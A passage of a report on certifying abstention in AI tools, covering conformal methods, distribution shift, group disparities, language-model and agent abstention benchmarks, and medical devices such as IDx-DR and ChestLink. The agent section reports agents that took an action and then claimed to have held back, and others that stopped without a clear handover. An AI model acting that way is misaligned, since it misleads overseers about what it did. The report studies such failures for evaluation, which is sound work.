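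Reweighting cannot correct the concept shift, because the requests have not changed. New labels restored the target at 5%. At 10%, recalibration made the tool abstain on everything, which is safe but leaves users without a tool. This was probably the right result, because if one in ten of the most confident answers is wrong, no threshold can be certified to keep errors below 10%.

Someone also has to notice the shift before collecting new labels, and until then the tool keeps answering at the old threshold. The researchers ran a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and checked two signals at 40 points, with a correction for the repeated testing. Within 2,000 probes it detected a 2.5% concept shift only 11.3% of the time. A monitor that labels 5% of 2,000 cases gets only 100 labels. If the usual error rate is 5%, the rate observed in 100 labels has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points,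 so a rise of 2.5 points is hard to distinguish from chance.

### Satellite images under cloud

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence still distinguishes errors from correct predictions as images get worse. They fitted a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image models, about half of them trained on satellite or aerial pictures and most of the rest on ordinary photographs. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur, at five levels of severity, to the test images in four datasets.

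| Corruption | Accuracy on clean images | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

On clean images, dropping the least confident 10% of answers raised accuracy. This gain shrank to zero as the corruption grew, and for a few models under cloud or noise, dropping those answers slightly lowered accuracy. Under cloud, the average gap from ideal abstention rose from 3.8 points on clean images to 18.7 at severity 3 and 20.1 at severity 5.

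The most severe cloud is an unfair test of ranking because it covers the whole image and leaves the classifiers with few right answers to keep. Motion blur is a fairer test because the classifiers still got 47% of the most blurred images right. Even so, the average gap rose from 4.5 to 14.8 points over the range of blur.

A certified tool keeps a fixed threshold, so it can abstain on far more than 10% of cases if its confidence falls, but the models often stayed confident when they were wrong. Averaged over 15 models, a model was wrong with more than 90% confidence on 9.9% of the corrupted test images. This figure leaves out errors on images whose internal representation moved by the median amount or less. A tool with a threshold of 0.90 would have answered all the images counted, so its joint error would have been at least 9.9%.

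The usual corrections did not solve the problem. At cloud severity 3, temperature scaling fitted on 400 clean images left an average gap of about 40 points between confidence and accuracy for the models trained on satellite and aerial images. Deep ensembles helped somewhat, but worsened one model's calibration at severity 5. A Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing abstention on how unusual an image's internal representation is, instead of on confidence, but did not test this.

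Calibration on clean images would have been a poor guide for a buyer who needed a model that stays calibrated under cloud. The 16 models' rankings on clean images and at cloud severity 3 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. The models trained on satellite images were about as well calibrated as the others on clean images but worse at every severity of every corruption.

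### Artificial shifts and real ones

Most of these experiments changed one thing at a time. Researchers who create a shift know what changed and by how much, and they know the right answers because they started from labelled cases. A hospital that merges with a clinic may know none of this, and the patients, the scanner and the definition of an urgent scan may all change at once.

The severity scales are arbitrary too. Moderate artificial cloud cut accuracy by 50 points. By comparison, Lehmann and colleagues cite the EarthShift benchmark, in which eight geospatial models lost roughly 15 to 20 percent of their performance under real changes of region, sensor and date. EarthShift measured only accuracy, so it does not show whether abstention still worked. Lehmann and colleagues also kept the underlying models fixed, and models fully retrained for each task might behave differently.

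These benchmarks can therefore show that a certificate fails under a given change, and sometimes which repair works, but not how often such changes happen in hospitals or banks. Estimating that would require following certified tools at many sites and labelling a sample of their answers.

### Abstention can widen differences between groups

Even when the data doesn't shift, abstaining can lower a tool's overall error rate while barely lowering it, or even raising it, for some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones et al., 2020) calls this failure insidious because average accuracy improves and the tool appears to be working.

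The problem arises especially when a classifier has learned a spurious correlation. Suppose most of the urgent scans in the training data came from a portable scanner. The classifier may learn to treat that scanner's image quality as a sign of urgency, and then confidently label an urgent patient's scan from the ordinary machine "normal". Raising the confidence threshold makes the classifier abstain on other patients' doubtful cases, but it still gives this patient the wrong answer.

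Jones and colleagues explain the effect with margins. A margin is the classifier's confidence in its answer, positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. The table below shows an invented example with three groups, whose margins are normally distributed with the same spread. The tool abstains when a margin is within one standard deviation of zero.

| Group's accuracy without abstention | Error without abstention | Answer rate with abstention | Selective error |
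|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 47% | 7% |
| 60% | 40% | 33% | 32% |
| 40% | 60% | 33% | 68% |

Abstention helps the 80% group much more than the 60% group, and the difference between their error rates grows from 20 to 25 points. In the 40% group, most of the confident answers are wrong, so abstaining raises the error rate. The less accurate groups also get fewer answers, and Jones and colleagues left the fairness of unequal answer rates to later work.

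They found that abstention can still work well if the classifier is equally accurate for every group before it abstains. According to a survey, *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), they used a training method called group distributionally robust optimization, which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. To use it in this form, the developer has to know the groups in the training data. This method changes the classifier itself, whereas recalibrating the threshold only changes which of its answers are kept.

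A separate certificate for each group would expose such differences, but some groups may then get no answers. Priye and colleagues compared one overall certificate with one per group on four tasks, at a target precision of 90%.

| Task | Groups | Answer rate, one certificate | Answer rate, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderating comments | 5 | 97% | 85% |
| Classifying skin lesions | 7 lesion types | 52% | 46% |
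| Recommending films | 18 genres | 32% | 4% |
| Checking a language model's software calls | 4 | 17% | 9% |

They also tested the method on a dataset of requests to a conversational assistant, covering 18 subject areas. When the method could not merge groups from different areas, the answer rate fell by 17 to 25 points, and on average fewer than six of the 18 areas had any certified answers. If the groups were patients of different ages or ethnicities, a rule requiring separate certificates could leave some groups without the tool, especially those with the least calibration data.

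### Rare outcomes

People with a rare outcome are also a group, and ordinary conformal prediction can miss nearly all of them. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested this on 15 datasets from fields including credit, fraud detection, medicine and industry. The study used seven kinds of classifier, three calibration settings and ten random splits of the data, for a total of 3,150 runs, with a target set coverage of 90%.

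On average, the prediction sets contained the true label for only 30.5% of rare cases. In a dataset of Taiwanese credit-card clients, 22% of whom defaulted, the sets contained the true label for 57.7% of defaulters. In a dataset where 1.7% of records had a truck fault, the sets from one family of classifiers contained the true label for under 1% of the faulty records. The marginal guarantee allows this because rare cases have little effect on average coverage.

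The Mondrian method, which calibrates each outcome separately, raised average coverage of rare cases to 92.2%, as the theory predicts and as Vovk found with spam. But it also raised the share of cases deferred from 12.5% to 38.3%. A variant designed to reduce costs covered 97.7% of rare cases and deferred 71.9% of all cases. A classifier that never abstained, with its threshold adjusted for the cost of each error, correctly labelled 80% of the rare cases.

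With this method, the share of alarms that are false also rises as the outcome gets rarer. In the scan example, at least half of the "urgent" answers were wrong. With the truck fault and the same 10% miss rate, about 98 sound trucks and at most 17 faulty ones in every 1,000 trucks would get the single label "faulty", so at least 85% of those answers would be wrong.

Singh and colleagues also report that abstention saves money, but their cost figures are hard to reconcile. They count a missed rare case as 10 and a false alarm as 1. With a review cost of 0.5 per deferred case, they report an average cost of 0.313 per case for their method and 0.510 for the cost-adjusted classifier that never abstains. However, their summary table gives a cost of 0.021 for the version that defers 71.9% of cases. At 0.5 per deferral, review alone would add an average of 0.36 per case, so the 0.021 figure must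 leave out most of the review cost.

The savings also depend on how accurate the human reviewers are. In their main calculation, Singh and colleagues assume that reviewers always get deferred cases right. When they allowed for mistakes, abstention saved money under their standard settings only if reviewers were wrong less than 18% of the time. They kept that error rate constant, though they warn that reviewers who receive many deferred cases may tire and make more mistakes.

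## Experiments: abstention by language models on medical and legal questions

The scan tool chooses between two labels, and a radiologist can check its choice. A language model writes free text, so before certifying one, a hospital would have to decide what counts as an error, who judges the answers, and how to obtain a confidence score.

Suppose a patient asks about a painkiller, and the model gives the right dose but omits a warning about kidney disease. The hospital could count that answer as right, wrong or partly right, and the certified error rate would depend on that choice.

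Certification requires judging hundreds or thousands of answers, so researchers often use software to do it. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, checked several of these methods by hand. For trivia questions with short answers, they accepted any answer containing at least half the words of the reference answer, and this rule made no mistakes on 100 answers. On a dataset of puzzles about people's schedules, with often longer answers, the same rule made 13 mistakes in 100 and a similar word-matching rule made 45. Asking a language model to rate each answer's similarity to the reference answer out of 10, and accepting ratings of 7 or more, reduced the number of mistakes to 4 in 100.

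A certificate must account for the judge's mistakes. The true error rate is at most the measured rate plus the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers. For the schedule puzzles, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues allow 5 percentage points for this, so if the measured error rate is 10%, the true rate could be as high as 15%.

A model's confidence can be scored by the probability it assigns to its own text, but each extra word lowers that probability, so a long right answer can score below a short wrong one. The usual alternative is to ask the model the same question several times and count how many answers agree. This fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

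### Counting answers that agree

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues built on this idea with a method called conformal abstention. The model generates one main answer, then 10 more with some randomness. It judges how many of the 10 match the main answer, and the system abstains if the count is below a threshold. Conformal risk control sets the threshold from labelled questions, so the guarantee limits joint error, on average, for questions exchangeable with those.

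They tested the method on Gemini Pro, then a current Google model, with a joint-error target of 10%. After calibration on 3,200 schedule puzzles, one version of the agreement score gave a joint error of 8.2% and abstained on 11.7% of questions. Dividing 8.2% by the 88.3% it answered gives a selective error of about 9.3%. Using the probability of the text as the score, with a simpler way of setting the threshold, gave the same joint error but abstained on 22.8% of questions, so the selective error was about 10.6% even though the joint error was below the target. On the trivia questions, where answers were short, the two scores did about equally well.

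Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management*, replaced the fixed threshold with two that a program learns by trial and error. Depending on its confidence, the system gives one answer, a set of answers or none. They tested it only on multiple-choice questions and reported coverage above 90% on all ten datasets, but the program adjusted its thresholds using results from the test set, which removes the usual guarantee. Their measure of coverage also counts abstentions as successes where the model would have guessed wrong, so it is neither ordinary set coverage nor a limit on selective error.

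### Deleting doubtful claims

A long answer can be mostly right, and abstaining from all of it discards the correct claims too. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) proposed deleting only the doubtful claims. Their method, conformal factuality, has four steps.

1. A language model splits each answer into separate claims and scores each one, for example by counting how many of five alternative answers also contain it.
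2. People mark the false claims in a set of calibration answers. For each answer, the software finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim.
3. The software sorts these thresholds and picks one by the same rank rule as split conformal prediction.
4. For a new question, it deletes the claims that score below the threshold, and the language model joins the rest into a paragraph.

With a target of 80%, at least 80% of the filtered answers should contain no false claim, on average over calibration samples and new questions.

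Mohri and Hashimoto tried this on GPT-4, labelling by hand its answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept roughly half the claims. On questions people typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. With so few labelled answers, the result had a standard deviation of about 9 points across calibration samples.

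Filtering can leave little detail. GPT-4 described Zamfir Ralli-Arbore as an activist and historian, and gave details of his party, campaigns and research. After filtering, the biography included only his dates, his region and his description as a Romanian political activist.

In medicine, deleting a claim could make an answer more dangerous. Suppose a model writes that a patient can take a tablet twice a day and should stop if a rash appears. If the warning about the rash gets a low score, the filter removes it. Everything left is true, so the method counts the answer as correct.

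It also counts an empty answer as correct. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the accuracy of non-empty answers separately. Suppose that, of 1,000 filtered answers, 400 are empty and 100 contain a false claim. The method's headline accuracy is 90%, a joint error of 10%, but 100 of the 600 non-empty answers are wrong, a selective error of 16.7%.

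Chen and colleagues tested the method on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions, using several families of open models. At strict targets, it often left answers empty or too vague to use. The guarantee also failed under distribution shift and when the researchers added distracting material. The conditions were favourable in one respect, because the models received reference text meant to contain the information they needed. A hospital's search software might not find the right document, and filtering cannot add a fact that the model left out.

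The computation needed to score claims was less of a problem. Small models that check whether a passage supports a claim did at least as well as large language models asked for a confidence figure, and used less than a hundredth as much computation.

### Medical questions with an option to abstain

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of the difficulty of judging free-text answers. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) presents MedAbstain, a benchmark that uses about 1,000 questions based on American medical licensing exams and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a commercial collection of clinical questions. Each question appears in four versions, with or without an option to abstain and with or without its most important fact. GPT-4.1-mini made the incomplete versions by picking out the fact whose absence would most hinder a correct answer and rewriting the question without it.

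The researchers tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters and several of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. They also built conformal prediction sets with a 90% coverage target and treated larger sets as a sign of uncertainty. Offering the option to abstain enlarged the sets more than removing the key fact did. Part of this increase may be an artefact, since the abstention option is itself an extra label that a set can include.

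Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks models to reason step by step before answering, made little difference to accuracy or abstention. Switching on the built-in reasoning mode of Alibaba's Qwen models raised their accuracy slightly and made them abstain slightly less often. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from AbstentionBench, a collection of 35,000 unanswerable questions on which neither larger models nor chain-of-thought prompting solved the problem of abstention.

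To check whether abstaining was medically appropriate, annotators reviewed 49 of the incomplete questions and judged that a clinician would defer or ask for more information on 38. Qwen models abstained on only 5 of those 38 (13%) and on 2 of the other 11. With so few questions, the true rate for questions like those 38 could plausibly be from about 4% to 28%, which is still low.

The instructions may have discouraged abstention. The basic prompt told models that exactly one option was correct and asked them to "make your best effort and select the correct answer", which a developer who wanted a model to abstain would not write. The experiment shows that adding an option to abstain is not enough to make models use it, but a better prompt might have produced more abstentions.

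### Benefits claims with missing facts

Officials often need more information before they can decide a benefit claim. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems could tell when this was necessary. With help from Colorado's labour department, they wrote 250 questions about the state's unemployment insurance. In 139 of them, they left out one to four facts needed for the decision, so the correct response was "inconclusive".

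In one case, a worker quit after a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. Whether the worker qualifies depends partly on whether the cut was unreasonable and whether the worker objected to it. If the file doesn't mention an objection, an official has to ask whether there was one.

All the systems received the relevant statutes and the department's guidance. The researchers first used a short prompt that asked for a clear determination. They then gave three of the systems detailed instructions, which included answering "inconclusive" if a critical fact was missing. The table shows the share of cases each system got right.

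| System | Complete cases, short prompt | Missing facts, short prompt | Complete cases, detailed prompt | Missing facts, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | not tested | not tested |

With the short prompt, GPT 5.2 deferred more often than the other models when facts were missing, yet still decided about 97 of those 139 cases. It got about 94 of the complete cases right, so at least half of its decisions were unjustified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 94 of the 139 cases, although none of the files contained a disqualifying fact. The detailed prompt made GPT 5.2 much more cautious, but its accuracy on complete cases fell by 17 points.

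Afane and colleagues' remedy, SPEC, first retrieves the relevant law and guidance, and one instance of a language model turns them into a checklist. A second compares each item with the facts of the case and marks the items that the file does not address. A third reviews this work and can overturn it. If a critical fact is still missing, the system answers "inconclusive" and lists what the official needs to find out.

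Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, SPEC got 89% of both complete and incomplete cases right. Without a separate reviewer, accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 70%. Other prompting methods with added instructions to look for gaps did not work as well. One of them recognised 96% of incomplete cases but got only 53% of complete ones right.

SPEC is a large improvement, but its 89% accuracy overstates the share of its decisions that were sound. It decided about 15 cases that lacked essential facts and got about 99 complete cases right. In the other 12 or so complete cases, it decided wrongly or deferred needlessly, so its selective error was between about 13% and 22%. SPEC also has no adjustable threshold with a statistical guarantee, although a developer could test its error rate with the binomial bound.

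The test is also simpler than real casework. Afane and colleagues made cases incomplete by removing facts, whereas real files contain vague statements and disputes about which facts matter. They also used the same official guidance to write the questions and run SPEC, so other states or other kinds of claim could be harder.

### Agents that should not act

A language model that works as an agent can send emails, move money or delete files, so it has to abstain before it does something irreversible. Liu and colleagues tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs in a single detail. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair fully right, and one that decides at random whether to act gets at most 25% of pairs right.

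In one task, the user asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a privacy law. The file is marked 2024, but the official register lists the approved version as 2025. The agent should point out the conflict instead of writing the briefing.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. On average, models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and abstained correctly on 59.1% of those they should not have done. They refused tasks that would change something about as often as tasks that only required a report. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, where models got an average of 28% of pairs right.

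A test of only the final message would miss some failures. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it took the action but then claimed to have held back, or otherwise refused in words. Several agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In another 17.8% of these runs, the agent held back but did not clearly refuse or ask for help. That may prevent immediate harm, but a person meant to take over might not know that the agent has stopped. A certificate for an agent therefore needs to cover its actions as well as its answers, and to require a clear handover.

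### Guessing rates

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often newer models guess when they do not know. The firm calculates the share of questions not answered correctly on which a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

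One reason models guess may be that developers test them on benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong, an argument that *I-CALM* (2026) starts from. On such a benchmark, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, and abstaining scores 0.

A low guessing rate is useful, but it does not limit selective error, because the rate leaves out correct answers. For example, two hypothetical models might each face 1,000 questions.

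| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 59 | 36 |
| Abstentions | 41 | 864 |
| Guessing rate | 59/100 = 59% | 36/900 = 4% |
| Selective error | 59/959 = 6.2% | 36/136 = 26.5% |

Model B guesses far less often, but its selective error, the share of its answers that are wrong, is four times as high. A model that always abstained would have a guessing rate of zero. A low selective error on this test would apply only to questions like those tested. A hospital would need a sample of the questions its own patients or doctors ask, and an upper confidence limit on the error rate.

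### New prompts and updated models

A certificate for one set of prompts guarantees little about a different set. Exam questions and patients' messages overlap so little that the total variation distance between them is close to 1, so the earlier bound allows almost any rise in selective error.

Even a change in the mix of similar cases can greatly change selective error. In Afane and colleagues' test, 56% of cases lacked essential facts. If SPEC kept the same accuracy in an office where only 10% did, its selective error would be between about 1% and 12%, compared with 13% to 22% in the test. A certificate based on that office's cases could therefore no longer hold if the same software were used on a caseload like the test's.

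Changing the instructions has a similar effect. GPT 5.2 recognised 30% of incomplete cases with the short prompt and 90% with the detailed one. A certificate therefore has to specify the model, the full instructions, the documents the system can search and any tools it can use.

Updating a model can make it worse at abstaining. Liu and colleagues compared successive models from four families and found that abstention improved in the Claude and Gemini families, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting but worse at abstaining. Among pairs of tasks where the model carried out the permitted task correctly, GPT-5 failed to abstain on the other task 33.5% of the time, and GPT-5.1 46.8% of the time. A hospital that certified GPT-5 and then switched to GPT-5.1 could not assume that the error limit still held.

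An update to the model changes which answers are wrong even if patients ask the same questions, so monitoring the questions cannot detect the change. The hospital can at least run its old calibration questions through the new model. It can recalculate the error rate for multiple-choice questions at once, because it already has the right answers, but somebody has to judge the new free-text answers.

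Old questions become unreliable as a test if they have leaked into the new model's training data, because the model may then do better on them than on new ones. Reusing them for many updates also makes it more likely that a bad model will pass by luck, so the hospital would have to correct for repeated testing, as it does when it tries many thresholds.

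## Studies of use: hospital data, authorised devices and people who receive abstentions

Labels in hospital data often come from doctors' reports, which are sometimes wrong, whereas the right answers in a benchmark are known. Hospital staff also have to handle every case a system defers, which nobody has to do in a benchmark. Researchers have tried several of the methods above on hospital records, regulators have authorised devices that abstain, and experimenters have begun to test how people react when a system abstains.

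### Head scans in Boston

Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital built a real counterpart of the scan tool. Their model was designed to find bleeding on head CT scans, but it also detected tumours and other major abnormalities. It gives each slice of a scan a probability of abnormality, and a second step combines the slices into one score. A method called conformal triage then sorts the scans into high-risk, low-risk and uncertain groups, and the tool abstains on the uncertain group.

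The hospital chooses a minimum positive predictive value for the high-risk group and a minimum negative predictive value (the share of "low-risk" labels that are right) for the low-risk group. The software applies *Learn then Test* to each group separately, using exact binomial limits computed on a sample of local scans. The guarantee therefore covers each kind of answer individually, unlike a limit on overall selective error.

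The researchers used 3,000 of 9,122 consecutive scans to set up the system and the rest to test it. Pattern-matching software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and a senior neuroradiologist had checked them. With targets of 90% for the high-risk group and 95% for the low-risk group, conformal triage abstained on 14% of scans. It produced 8 false positives, 5% of the scans it flagged. When the same model classified every scan, using a threshold with a 95% negative predictive value, it produced 233 false positives, 45% of the scans it flagged.

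We can also use those percentages to estimate how many abnormal scans the model flagged. When it produced 233 false positives, they made up 45% of the scans it flagged, so it flagged about 518, of which about 285 were truly abnormal. When it produced 8, they made up 5%, so it flagged about 160, of which about 150 were abnormal. More than 100 abnormal scans therefore dropped out of the high-risk group, and most of them presumably moved to the uncertain group. That does little harm if radiologists read uncertain scans promptly, but it could do a lot if they treat only the flagged scans as urgent.

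The study also shows why the calibration sample has to be local and current. Before conformal triage, a neuroradiologist had written a rule by hand. It flagged a scan if at least three slices scored 0.9 or more, cleared it if no more than one slice scored above 0.6, and otherwise abstained. On one set of 827 scans, 92% of the scans it flagged were abnormal, but on the larger set the same rule achieved only 70%.

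The new thresholds, taken from the larger set, also fell short when the researchers applied them to the 827 scans, which a neuroradiologist with more than 30 years' experience had labelled carefully. The high-risk group met its target, but the low-risk group missed it. The researchers attribute this to routine reports being more likely to miss abnormalities, which left too many scans labelled "normal" in the calibration data. A certificate based on routine reports limits only how often the tool disagrees with those reports, and collecting more of them would not fix this.

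All of this was retrospective. Radiologists had already read the scans, and no patient's care depended on the tool.

### What to tell the doctor about a deferred patient

When conformal triage abstains, the doctor learns only that the prediction was too uncertain. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* presents StratCP, which provides a guarantee for the deferred patients as well. StratCP runs in two stages on top of an existing medical model.

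The first stage selects patients whose predictions are reliable enough to act on. Like the method of Jin and Candès, it limits the false discovery rate, for example to 5%.

The second stage gives each remaining patient a prediction set. StratCP runs the selection rule on the calibration cases too, and sets the threshold for the prediction sets using only the cases it would have deferred. An ordinary conformal threshold would be wrong here because it comes from all patients, and the deferred ones are harder than average. With a 95% target, the sets contain the true diagnosis for at least 95% of deferred patients, again on average.

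The lab tested StratCP on retinal images and on slides of brain tumours. With 39 possible eye conditions and a 5% error budget, StratCP selected an average of 119.2 patients and got 4.8% of them wrong. Standard conformal prediction selected 97.5 and got 4.0% wrong. The difference was more serious for a tumour mutation called IDH, which affects diagnosis. Among the patients whom standard conformal prediction selected as having the mutation, 9.6% were wrongly classified, nearly twice the budget, compared with 4.6% for StratCP. Jin and Candès found the same failure of standard conformal prediction in drug discovery.

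A set of possible diagnoses is useful only if a doctor can act on it. StratCP has an optional step that favours related labels, such as neighbouring grades of diabetic eye disease, so that the diagnoses in a set tend to call for similar follow-up. The lab also proposes diagnosing some gliomas, a type of brain tumour, from the ordinary stained slide alone, which would save the cost and delay of molecular tests. The fractional patient counts are presumably averages over repeated splits of existing data. If so, the savings are projections, since no doctor has yet skipped a test because of the method.

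### Two mammography products

Hospitals usually compare diagnostic software by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that AUC can mislead a buyer who wants the software to clear patients without human review.

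Their method, the safety-aware ROC, again starts with a minimum positive predictive value and a minimum negative predictive value. It finds the score above which cases meet the positive minimum and the score below which cases meet the negative minimum, and sends cases with scores in between to a radiologist. They tested it on two products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared, using 1,000 past screening mammograms from Massachusetts General Hospital, 400 of them with cancer.

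| | Product 1 | Product 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.928 | 0.882 |
| Mammograms cleared if no cancer may be missed | 167 | 290 |

Product 1 was better at ranking patients overall. But the number of mammograms a product can clear without missing a cancer depends on its lowest-scoring cancer, and Product 1 gave at least one cancer a very low score. One unusual patient could therefore reverse the result. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds this strict depend on very few cases.

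"No missed cancers" describes the result on those 1,000 mammograms and is not a guarantee for new ones. The software chose the cut-off using the known diagnoses. By the rank argument used for prediction sets, if future cancers are exchangeable with the 400 in the study, a new one has at most a 1 in 401 chance (about 0.25%) of scoring below all of them. For the cut-off from this one sample, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is about 0.75%, assuming independent draws. Kim and colleagues suggest that future versions could use conformal risk control to set the cut-offs.

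Cancers also made up 40% of the cases in the study, a far higher share than in real screening. If cancers and benign cases kept the same scores in real screening, a smaller share of the cleared cases would be cancers and a larger share of the flagged cases would be benign, as in the example of the two hospitals.

### An eye test that can return no result

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes). Staff at a primary care clinic photograph both eyes, and the software reports that more than mild disease is present, that it is not, or that the images are too poor to judge. No eye doctor reviews the result. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence.

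This was a prospective trial, unlike the hospital studies above. Ten clinics enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The operators had never photographed eyes before and had four hours of training. Professional photographers then took better images with a different camera, and three expert readers graded them without seeing the software's answer. Of the 900 people, 819 had both an expert grade and a result from the software.

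| Software's answer | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Sensitivity was 87.4% (173/198) and specificity was 89.5% (556/621). According to the FDA summary, 96.1% of patients (819 of 852) received a usable result. In this report's terms, that share is the answer rate, and the selective error was 11% (90/819).

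That error rate is high for a device that abstains. IDx-DR abstains only when image quality is poor, so it always gives an answer on a sharp photograph, even if the case is borderline. A confidence threshold would defer some of those cases too, but it would increase referrals.

The trial was also less strict than a certificate would be. The company and the FDA had set a sensitivity threshold of 85%, and the observed sensitivity was 87.4%. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 81.9% to 92.9%, so the trial did not show with 95% confidence that the device finds at least 85% of cases.

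The software rejected the images of 38 patients who had a reference grade, and 10 of these patients (26%) had the disease. That is about the same rate as among patients who got a result, so a missing result is no reassurance. (The summary elsewhere counts 33 patients without a result, which gives the 96.1%.) The device's label says that such patients must be retested immediately or referred to an eye care provider. The protection the device gives depends on whether this happens. If all 38 saw an eye doctor, 183 of the 208 people with the disease would reach one, or 88%. If none of them did, the figure would be 83%, even though the software's accuracy would be the same.

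A high answer rate can also depend on a lot of extra work that the rate doesn't show. In this case, 64.7% of patients completed the imaging protocol at the first attempt, and nearly a quarter needed three or more retries. Clinics made about 90 repeat attempts for every 100 patients. Nearly a quarter of patients needed drops to widen their pupils before the software would accept the images. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reports that, for a later version, the company listed "diagnosability" as a primary endpoint alongside sensitivity and specificity.

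### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink writes a chest X-ray report by itself only when it is confident that the X-ray is normal, and it sends every other film to a radiologist. Its Lithuanian developer, Oxipit, announced in March 2022 that ChestLink had received European certification in Class IIb, the second-highest risk class for medical devices (Oxipit, *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*). The imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026 (Sectra, *Oxipit*).

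The consultancy Hardian Health, in *Autonomous Radiology AI*, prefers to call this "partial autonomy". The restriction makes the tool easier to assess, because the only autonomous error it can make is to report an abnormal film as normal.

At the time of certification, Oxipit said ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays in pilots with 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*. If half of those X-rays were abnormal, 99% sensitivity would mean about 2,500 abnormal X-rays were reported as normal. The claim of no clinically relevant errors would then depend on who reviewed those X-rays and what they counted as relevant.

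In a study from Oulu, Finland, *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*, Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022) ran ChestLink on 9,579 past X-rays of adults in primary care. They worked with Oxipit, which employed one of them. ChestLink classified 1,701 X-rays as normal, an answer rate of 17.8%. After the team removed errors made by the software that read the old reports, 156 of these classifications still conflicted with the original radiologist's report. If the radiologist was right in every case, the selective error was 9.2%.

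Two radiologists then re-read the 156 films and decided that 147 showed only insignificant findings, such as healed rib fractures and slight thickening of the lining of the lungs. They confirmed the other nine as misses: four slightly enlarged hearts, four faint opacities and one small pool of fluid beside a lung. The selective error fell to 0.5%, with a 95% upper limit of about 0.9%.

Many of those 147 judgments are probably right, since radiologists do record harmless findings. But the procedure could only lower the error count. When ChestLink and the original radiologist both called a film normal, the team checked the written report without having the image read again, so the count excluded anything both had missed. The team also treated findings visible only in side views as insignificant, because the software did not yet analyse those views.

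In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested the tool on sicker patients, using 1,529 films from hospitals in and around Copenhagen. AuntMinnie's *ai autonomous reporting could improve workflows* confirms that the software was ChestLink. Its sensitivity was 99.1%, nearly as high as in Oulu. But according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review by Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), 10 of the 130 films that ChestLink called normal were abnormal.

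The table compares the two ChestLink studies with Subramanian and colleagues' study of a different system. That study is also in the review and covers about a million films from India.

| Study | Films called normal | Abnormal among them | Selective error | Share of all abnormal films missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oulu (ChestLink) | 1,701 | 9 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Copenhagen (ChestLink) | 130 | 10 | 7.7% | 0.9% |
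| India (another system) | 1,010,825 | 1,011 | 0.1% | 33% |

In Copenhagen 72% of the films were abnormal, so even a miss rate under 1% put errors among a small number of "normal" reports. In India only 0.3% were abnormal, so a program that called every film normal would have had a selective error of 0.3%. The actual system reduced this to 0.1% but missed a third of the abnormal films. A certificate for this kind of tool needs a limit on each of the measures in the last two columns.

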